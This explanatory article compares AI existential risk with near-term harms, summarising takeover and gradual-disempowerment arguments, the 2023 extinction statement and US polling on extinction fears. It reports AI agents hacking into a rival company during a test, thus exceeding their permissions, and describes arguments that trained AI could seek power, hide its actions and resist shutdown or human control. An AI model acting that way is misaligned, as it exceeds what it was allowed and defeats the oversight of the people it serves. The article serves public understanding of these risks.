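# Public concern about existential risk from AI, and efforts to bring it to leaders' attention

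## How existential risk differs from near-term harm

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. The term "extinction risk" covers only the first of these outcomes. Near-term harm is damage that AI already does, or that people expect it to do soon, such as lost jobs, misinformation, biased decisions and injury to children. Most people who worry about AI worry first about near-term harm. A smaller group, including some of the people who build the most capable systems, worries most about existential risk and has spent years trying to get political leaders to share that worry.

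The definition of existential risk comes from philosophy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses Toby Ord's definition, which covers any outcome that ends humanity or causes an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Nick Bostrom, who did much to systematize the idea, defined it more broadly to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Both definitions depend on whether recovery is possible. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet either definition if the survivors could rebuild.

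### What people fear

The novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility of humans losing control to machines in 1863, and Alan Turing repeated the warning in 1950. The modern argument, as Kasirzadeh lays it out, rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If both are true, a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could destroy humanity without malice. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain matter it can use.

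Paul Christiano's version of the argument relies less on thought experiments. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and joined the board of the company's foundation in September 2026. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he argued that such training could give AI agents a motive to seek power, conceal their actions and undermine human control. He also thinks AI may soon take over AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. Alignment would then get harder as the consequences of failure became more serious.

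Catastrophic misuse can happen even when AI follows instructions, because a person, group or government can direct it to help make a weapon. In these discussions, the weapon is usually a pathogen.

Some people fear that humans could gradually lose power to AI without any AI rebelling or anyone intending harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, organisations that keep humans in charge would lose ground to those that do not, and institutions would have less reason to look after people. Humans would eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they could not feed themselves.

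Near-term harms are easier to describe because many have already happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* notes that the review also covers child sexual abuse material, and attributes the spread of such material to many of the tools being free, anonymous and usable without any skill. The review was less definite about jobs in February 2026. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it found no clear fall in overall employment but less demand for entry-level workers in creative professions. Kasirzadeh's catalogue adds discrimination by biased systems, mass surveillance, leaks of personal data and the energy that training consumes.

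### What the labels run together

"Near-term" and "existential" are not natural opposites, because the first describes timing and the second describes outcome. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found a similar confusion in the older labels "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers used for at least four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a concern can rank high on one and low on another. It also helps to compare existential risk and near-term harm by who gets hurt and who is responsible.

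Take severity. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 scenarios, once for likelihood and once for impact. Both groups rated existential scenarios as less likely than the others and more damaging. Someone who ranks dangers by likelihood and someone who ranks them by damage can therefore put the same list in nearly opposite orders without disagreeing about a single fact. (People do seem to hold the two kinds of danger apart in their minds, since a factor analysis by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, separated survey answers about them.)

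Existential risk differs from near-term harm because it involves damage that would be permanent for humanity as a whole. Some near-term harms can be reversed, such as a bank's refusal of a loan because of a biased model, but many are permanent for their victims. For example, nobody can fully undo the circulation of an abuse image for the child it depicts.

The evidence for existential risk differs from the evidence for near-term harm in kind as well as in amount. There are documented cases of near-term harm, though Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain scarce. There can be no past cases of human extinction, so the evidence for that risk consists of arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of present systems, which experts interpret very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites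 a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high numbers.

Near-term harms also fall unevenly, on people such as an applicant whom a system misjudges, a teenager in a faked photograph or a graduate who cannot find a first job. These people can complain, sue or organise. Extinction would affect everyone, including people not yet born, so there is no distinct group of victims to press the case. Many present harms can be traced to a fraudster or a negligent company, and a developer that lost control of a superintelligence would be easy enough to name. Responsibility for gradual loss of control is harder to assign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as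 unintentional and as the work of many agents at once. A firm that contributes to it by replacing staff with software is doing something ordinary and legal.

### Existential risks that may arrive soon

The old labels are most outdated in how they divide concerns by time, which was a poor guide to people's disagreements even in 2020. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

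Since then, several prominent researchers have moved their dates forward. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said OpenAI has predicted AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, while his own forecast ran from several months to several years. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts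 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. These figures are personal judgements rather than measurements of the risk, but for anyone who holds such beliefs, extinction is a near-term problem.

Systems already in use may also have effects that last for generations, for instance if biased decisions entrench inequality or constant data collection changes how much privacy people expect. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected these long-term effects of existing technology.

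### Hard cases

If a small group used an AI model to help design a virus and then released it, the outcome could be anything from a local outbreak to extinction. Most of that range, including outcomes with millions of deaths, is not existential. Whether an outcome is existential depends on how many people survive and what they can rebuild. Hinton names engineered viruses among the ways AI could end humanity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The precaution is the same whether or not the outcome would be existential, because a developer who blocks a model's advice on pathogens cannot know how far a particular outbreak would have spread.

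Mass unemployment is usually considered a near-term harm, but it would become existential if it were permanent and people lost political power as a result. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If wages disappeared, people would lose most of their influence over what the economy produces, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens. People might still live comfortably on welfare payments or shares while deciding very little, or, in a harsher version, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

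Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies notice what is happening to them and organise, resist and fight over it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, so resistance would weaken as the need for it grew. The disagreement is over whether people would lose the means to resist before they saw a reason to. History cannot settle this, because every society so far has needed most people's work.

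Misinformation that disables democratic government is harder to call existential, because countries have lost democracy and regained it. By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, one reason they could is that even the worst regimes depended on people and collapsed if they failed those people badly enough. A government with AI to do its work might not face that limit. A paralysed democracy might also fail to deal with some other catastrophe. In both cases, misinformation is one of several causes, and something else makes the damage permanent.

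When AI agents act outside their instructions, the immediate harm can be small while the worry is large. The L.A. Times reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into a rival company during a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem. OpenAI promised tighter monitoring and temporarily paused the training of one powerful model. Judged by severity and reversibility, this was a modest near-term harm. But if the loss-of-control argument is right, we should expect systems to take forbidden routes to their goals, as these agents did. Christiano counts recent incidents as public evidence that the risk is no longer merely theoretical. How much they prove is debatable. They show that the tendency exists, but not that a system could keep control against people determined to take it back. Optimists also point out that even a very strong AI would need humans to build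 and run things in the physical world.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Several of these cases become existential only in combination with something else, and Kasirzadeh built a theory around that possibility. She calls the familiar picture the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions from many AI systems could weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but add up to a significant total.

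In her example, set in 2040, several harms combine to end civilisation, though none would have done so alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and badly secured household devices have given attackers a way into critical networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot coordinate a response because nobody believes them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

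Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach everyone, but societies recovered from it, so it is not evidence that a worldwide collapse would become permanent, which is the step her scenario most depends on. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies here, although Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process does allow for local recoveries along the way. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment and asks for computer simulations to test it.

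Even as a possibility, the accumulative hypothesis weakens the idea that the two camps are concerned with separate subjects. Under this hypothesis, bias, disinformation and job loss could contribute to existential risk, and Kasirzadeh calls the usual dichotomy "epistemically unsound". She does not say that every social harm has existential potential. If every harm did, the word "existential" would no longer help anyone set priorities. She also recommends different remedies for the two kinds of risk. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulation, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks.

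### The 2023 extinction statement

Kasirzadeh also signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, the text that did most to make the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" common. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to its short preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief statement would let the growing number who took them seriously learn of one another.

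The statement's influence came from the people who signed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and professors from Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

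The one-sentence statement had to leave out a good deal for so many different people to sign it. It gives no probability, date or policy, and TRT World's *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI* noted at the time that it did not explain how AI would cause extinction. It also does not rank extinction above present harms. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation while also confronting the threat to human existence. Governments met in England that November to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but the timing does not show that the statement led to the meeting.

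### Who stresses which concern

The people who stress existential risk include many AI safety researchers, some heads and staff of the leading AI companies, and non-profits that exist to campaign on the subject. They argue that a harm that reaches everyone and allows no second attempt deserves attention even at modest odds. Hinton has said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of biased AI, are not "existentially serious" in the way his own are. They also argue that waiting for proof is a mistake, because it may arrive only with the catastrophe. "We can't afford to wait until we see more signs of increasing capabilities," said David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

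Near-term harm is the main concern of many AI ethics researchers, and of trade unions, teachers and parents' groups. They argue that these harms are demonstrated, affect people alive now and can be remedied, whereas superintelligence is speculative. Some add that today's injustices are as grave as anything AI might do later. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. These critics also distrust those who warn of doom. They think such warnings make AI look more impressive and serve the interests of AI companies, which may welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. The linguist Emily Bender described a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as "dripping with AI hype".

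The companies add to that suspicion because their leaders warn of extinction but keep building AI. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* lists three reasons they give for continuing: the benefits may outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and a less careful rival would get there first. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the fear is a marketing stunt and wrote that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press.

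The groups are less divided than their arguments suggest. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign on extinction risk, endorsed it too.

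## What a survey question about extinction measures

Estimates of how many people fear extinction from AI depend heavily on the question asked. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 4% of American adults considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Changes in opinion over those three years may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because American polls from the spring of 2023 alone were already almost as far apart.

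### Worry, likelihood, severity, priority and rank

Pollsters most often ask about concern. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, had criticised the same question when YouGov used it in 2023. Respondents might be reporting how probable they think the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand can honestly answer "very concerned" because the event is everyone's death.

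Elsey and Moss tried to measure anxiety alone by asking how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so presumably even fewer worried that much about extinction in particular.

Likelihood questions measure what people expect to happen rather than how they feel about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Severity questions measure how bad people think an outcome would be if it happened. They reveal little about extinction on its own, because only one answer makes much sense, but they are useful for comparing extinction with other harms.

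Priority questions ask whether somebody should act, for example whether the government should treat the control of AI as important. Respondents don't have to choose between issues, because they can call every item on the list very important.

Rank questions force people to choose between risks. Rethink Priorities had people pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, and asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. This format doesn't record second choices, so AI would score zero if everyone thought nuclear war was the most likely cause and AI a close second. YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 16% included robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Ranks are also relative, so AI's share could fall during a nuclear crisis even if nobody had changed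 their mind about AI.

### What distorts the answers

Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. It is strongest in agree-or-disagree questions. One of the agree-or-disagree questions used in 2023 by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group that favours tighter rules on AI, asked voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is the claim in the Center for AI Safety's statement. A voter who had never considered the matter would have had no obvious reason to disagree. Pollsters can estimate the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If majorities agree with both, the results are little evidence of what voters believe.

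Including the other side of an argument has a similar use. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the question's wording. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and it estimated support at 51%. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because YouGov still found 60% support when it included a short statement of opposition in another version.

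The description of AI may matter more. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Its survey also offered finer gradations of good and harm, so the results are not directly comparable, but Elsey and Moss suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made respondents think of hostile machines.

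Verbal scales are vague, and "risk" is especially vague because it mixes probability with severity. Someone who shares the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% could reasonably call the risk "moderate", because 5% is a low number, or "significant", because a 5% chance of extinction is frightening. The same person could tell another pollster that extinction was "not very likely".

Many questions also leave out a time limit. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked a similar question with no time limit, 44% answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". The answer scales differed too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an option, so respondents could acknowledge a small risk without being counted in the 9% or 22%.

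Few people have studied this subject. In August 2025, 40% of Americans told YouGov that they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". When YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer to its extinction question in 2026, 18% chose it. In Quinnipiac's published figures, only 2% had no opinion on human survival.

Three polls about AI and jobs from spring 2026 do not support the assumption that omitting a "not sure" option inflates the worried answer. YouGov offered the option, and 64% said that AI would reduce the number of jobs, 7% that it would increase it, 11% that it would have no effect and 18% that they were not sure. CBS News (2026) published results for a similar question without the option, and 65% expected fewer jobs, 18% more and 17% no effect. The share expecting fewer jobs was almost the same as in the YouGov poll, while the share expecting more was over twice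 as large. In Quinnipiac University (2026), which recorded 5% as giving no answer, 70% expected fewer jobs and 7% more. People without a firm view evidently choose some answer when they are not offered "not sure", but it is hard to predict which one.

Survey results depend on the sample as well as the wording. YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, and weights the results to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random and then invited. A margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, but not for differences between people who volunteer for surveys and people who do not. Rethink Priorities, which also used an online pool, tested whether online volunteers understate the public's worry because they are unusually comfortable with technology.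 Infrequent internet users did tend to be more concerned, but weighting for internet use hardly changed the estimates.

Some respondents may also understate their concern for fear of looking foolish. Elsey and Moss tested for this by asking people to guess how many others thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have hidden their own concern but attributed it to others, or they may have guessed badly. Elsey and Moss could not tell which from the survey.

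Whoever pays for a poll chooses the questions, their order and which results to publish. An advocacy group benefits from a large majority, and a news organisation from a striking headline. A sponsor's interest does not determine the result, since Rethink Priorities hoped to inform efforts to reduce AI risk and still published some of the lowest figures on record. But it is a reason to look for the full questionnaire. YouGov asked its 2026 extinction question after others about conscious machines and whether to trust AI with deadly force, which probably did not reassure respondents. It also noted in its release that it had asked a further 55 questions that it did not report.

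### Four polls from autumn 2026

Four national polls came out in the United States within about three weeks of one another, after several current and former employees of AI companies had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results of a poll that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll by CBS and YouGov. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the fieldwork details of Quinnipiac's poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the last of the four, conducted by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

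| Poll | Fieldwork | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, online, 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, all other answers 37% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people; worry that people will use it to do harm | Most worry about AI acting on its own; even more worry about people using it |
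| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Which is the greater concern | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents 33%, neither (volunteered) 2%, no opinion 12% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | Extremely or very important, about 80% |

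Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure includes everyone who answered "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate". Without the 26% who answered "moderate", it falls to 37%, the same share who gave a lower answer or none. An editor could therefore have produced a majority for either side by choosing where to put the moderate group. "Moderate" is also an easy answer for someone who has no strong view.

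The 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so saying they believe it "could" is imprecise. People who think the risk is tiny also believe that it could, and the share who think it possible may well be higher than 63%. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* used the more precise wording, "at least" a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a judgement about risk as an emotion. When YouGov asked Americans in spring 2026 which words described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

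The scale is odd because "almost certain" describes a probability, while "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk. Politico's question also had no time limit, so the 17% who chose "almost certain" are less startling than they look beside the 10% chance within a decade that Hinton thought reasonable. Some of them may have meant that humanity will end eventually and that AI is as likely a cause as any, and others may have picked the strongest answer to show how they felt about AI companies.

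Quinnipiac's 73% also falls, to 38%, without the people who were only "somewhat concerned." That is still larger than the 25% who were not so concerned or not concerned at all, so the poll shows more strong worry than indifference. The same exclusion lowers YouGov's spring figure from 45% to 18%.

Quinnipiac found 73% of respondents concerned and YouGov found 45%, although both pollsters asked about concern and offered four substantive answers. YouGov's "not sure" option cannot explain the whole difference, since counting every unsure person as concerned would raise its total to 63%, still ten points short. Quinnipiac's wording was much easier to agree with. AI "could potentially threaten" human survival if there is a small chance that it endangers us, whereas YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. The polls probably used different methods as well. *More than half of the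 U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac ran its previous AI poll by phone, and the September release mentions answers that people "volunteered", which suggests interviewers again. The polls were also six months apart, and news in that time could have changed people's views. No experiment has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the gap.

Quinnipiac asked people whether humans misusing AI or AI acting on its own concerned them more, so the 33% who chose AI acting on its own leaves out those who worry about it but worry more about human misuse. CBS asked about the two separately and found that most people worried about each, with human misuse ahead. The survival question doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity, so the 73% includes people who expect a terrorist to build a virus with a chatbot's help as well as people who expect a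 machine to rebel.

CBS made a smaller slip by confusing worry with expectation, though many people worry about things they do not expect to happen. Its article describes people who worry that AI will harm humans, but the accompanying video, presented by Salvanto, is titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*.

The AP-NORC figure is the highest of all and has the least to do with extinction. "Human control" could mean preventing a superintelligence from seizing power or having a person check an automated loan decision. About as many respondents wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, as one would expect when a question lets people endorse everything. AP-NORC reported its result more strictly than Quinnipiac in one respect, since it counted only "extremely" and "very" important.

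### How one public gives 4% and 73%

In spring 2023, polls taken within about six weeks of each other produced figures from 4% to 61%, though opinion had little time to change. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities polled on 21 April and got 4%, 9% or 22%, depending on whether it asked for the top threat, about the next 10 years or about the next 50. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, which Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) dates to 16 May, found that 61% believed AI could threaten the future of civilisation.

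The same opinion can produce different answers in different polls. For example, a woman might think there is a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 50 years and a somewhat higher chance that nuclear war will. Asked for the most likely cause of extinction, she names nuclear war, so she is not among the 4%. She would probably call extinction from AI "slightly likely", which keeps her out of the 9% and the 22%. But a 3% chance of losing everyone she knows is dreadful, so she tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and joins the 73%. She tells AP-NORC that human control of AI is very important, and with Politico she hesitates between "moderate" and something lower.

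Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took the AP-NORC poll, gave a similarly mixed picture. He told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He then brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said that people relate to it.

Respondents are not always as consistent as the imaginary woman. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI. The first figure should have been higher, because "a technology" could mean AI, nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The difference is within the polls' margins of error, but there is no sign of the expected increase. People seem to react to what a question makes them picture, and "a technology" is hard to picture.

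Each of these figures suits a different purpose, and none is the true level of concern. A campaigner can learn from the 4% that in 2023 few Americans thought of AI when they thought about the end of the world. The 73% suggests that a politician who raises the subject today is unlikely to meet complete disbelief. Whether voters will reward that politician depends on how the issue ranks against others, which the 73% does not measure.

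### Separating likelihood from severity

Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of "concern" by asking about likelihood and impact separately. In October 2023 they showed experts and voters 18 scenarios in random order, each on its own page. The scenarios ranged from biased hiring and lost privacy to a financial meltdown, a terrorist attack and extinction. For each, respondents used one slider, from 0% to 100%, to rate the chance that it would happen "in the next decade or two", and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate its effect on society.

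Both groups rated the existential scenarios as unlikely but high in impact. This helps explain why answers to single questions about concern are so unstable, since they depend on whether a person is thinking of likelihood or impact. Many people rate losing a job to AI fairly high on both, so answers to questions about it can vary less for this reason. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact, and they differed from experts on the likelihood of the existential scenarios in particular. The study could not show whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed.

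The survey's design also has weaknesses. Both sliders started at zero, which may have lowered hesitant respondents' answers. But respondents first read that advanced AI "is expected to transform society" in the coming decades, and that the survey was about which of its risks were most concerning, which could have raised their answers. The team emailed 8,000 people who had written machine learning papers and only 120 agreed to take part, so these experts may have been unusually worried or unusually calm. The team kept responses from 396 of 400 voters, but had to weight them so heavily to match the electorate that they carried about as much information as a random sample of 140. The broad pattern is believable because it appeared in both groups, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

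### What a good question would contain

A better question would name one outcome and a date. "How likely is it that AI will cause the death of every human being by 2050?" is blunt, but everyone who answers it is answering the same question. Permanent loss of control needs a separate question, since many people who worry about existential risk have that in mind and would not call it extinction. The answer options should be numerical, with several below 10%, because informed people disagree largely about whether the chance is negligible, 1% or 10%. When asked for a number, people with no idea often say 50%, but an explicit "not sure" option would catch some of them.

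A survey should then ask about concern separately, with the same wording for nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, because a figure such as 45% is hard to interpret alone. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. In 2026 it used the same response scale to ask about extinction and 15 other effects of AI. All 15 drew more concern than extinction, from 81% for deepfakes down to 65% for the reinforcement of social biases. Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys because the panel, the week and the answer options are the same.

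Some of these precautions are already routine. Pew Research Center (2026) reverses the order of "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited" for some respondents, so that neither answer benefits from coming first. It also publishes the exact wording and the full set of answers, including the share who didn't answer, so anyone can remove the middle category and see whether there is still a majority.

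A pollster who improves a question can no longer compare new answers with old ones. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is ambiguous and has no time limit, but its wording has stayed nearly the same since April 2023. The share of respondents who were concerned was 46% then and 45% in spring 2026, and a change in wording does not explain why the figures are so close. Asking half the sample the old question and the other half a better one would preserve the trend and show how much the wording matters.

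## Who worries about extinction, and how that has changed

About the same share of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI in the spring of 2026 as in the spring of 2023, though the share dipped by about ten points in between. The main evidence is YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, because few pollsters have asked about AI repeatedly in the same words. Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, calls comparable opinion data on AI rare.

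In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults to suppose that machines could one day do nearly all economically useful work better than a typical person. According to their report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), 12% expected the outcome to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That answer also covered disasters short of extinction, and the question described an imagined technology, so the 12% can't be treated as the start of YouGov's trend.

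### Three years of one question

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

YouGov (2023) took the first reading just after an open letter called for a pause in AI development. An earlier question in the poll quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have pushed the figure up. To check, YouGov polled again a few days later and asked about the pause after asking how concerned people were. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity before asking about their concern. The result was again 46%. Another YouGov poll that November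 found 43%.

Concern was lowest in the winter of 2024–25. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the 36% reading from around the start of December, and YouGov found 37% in March. By the end of June, YouGov (2025) found that concern was back at 43%.

Most of these polls have a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 43% to 45% means little. The fall from 46% is too large to be sampling error, especially since it appeared in two separate polls. The rise from 37% in March 2025 to 45% a year later is also larger than chance would normally produce. The share who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned changed even more, falling from 49% in March 2025 to 38% in YouGov's spring 2026 poll. The share answering "not sure" rose from 15% to 18%, so that fall doesn't all reflect new concern.

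In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The question was about likelihood rather than concern, so the result doesn't belong in the series on concern and isn't evidence of a steep rise.

Pew Research Center has a longer series on a broader subject. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned than excited":

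| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the national increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Millions of people first used a chatbot in that period, but the open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction were also published then, so the series can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the warnings. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023, then also levelled off, and was 9% in 2026.

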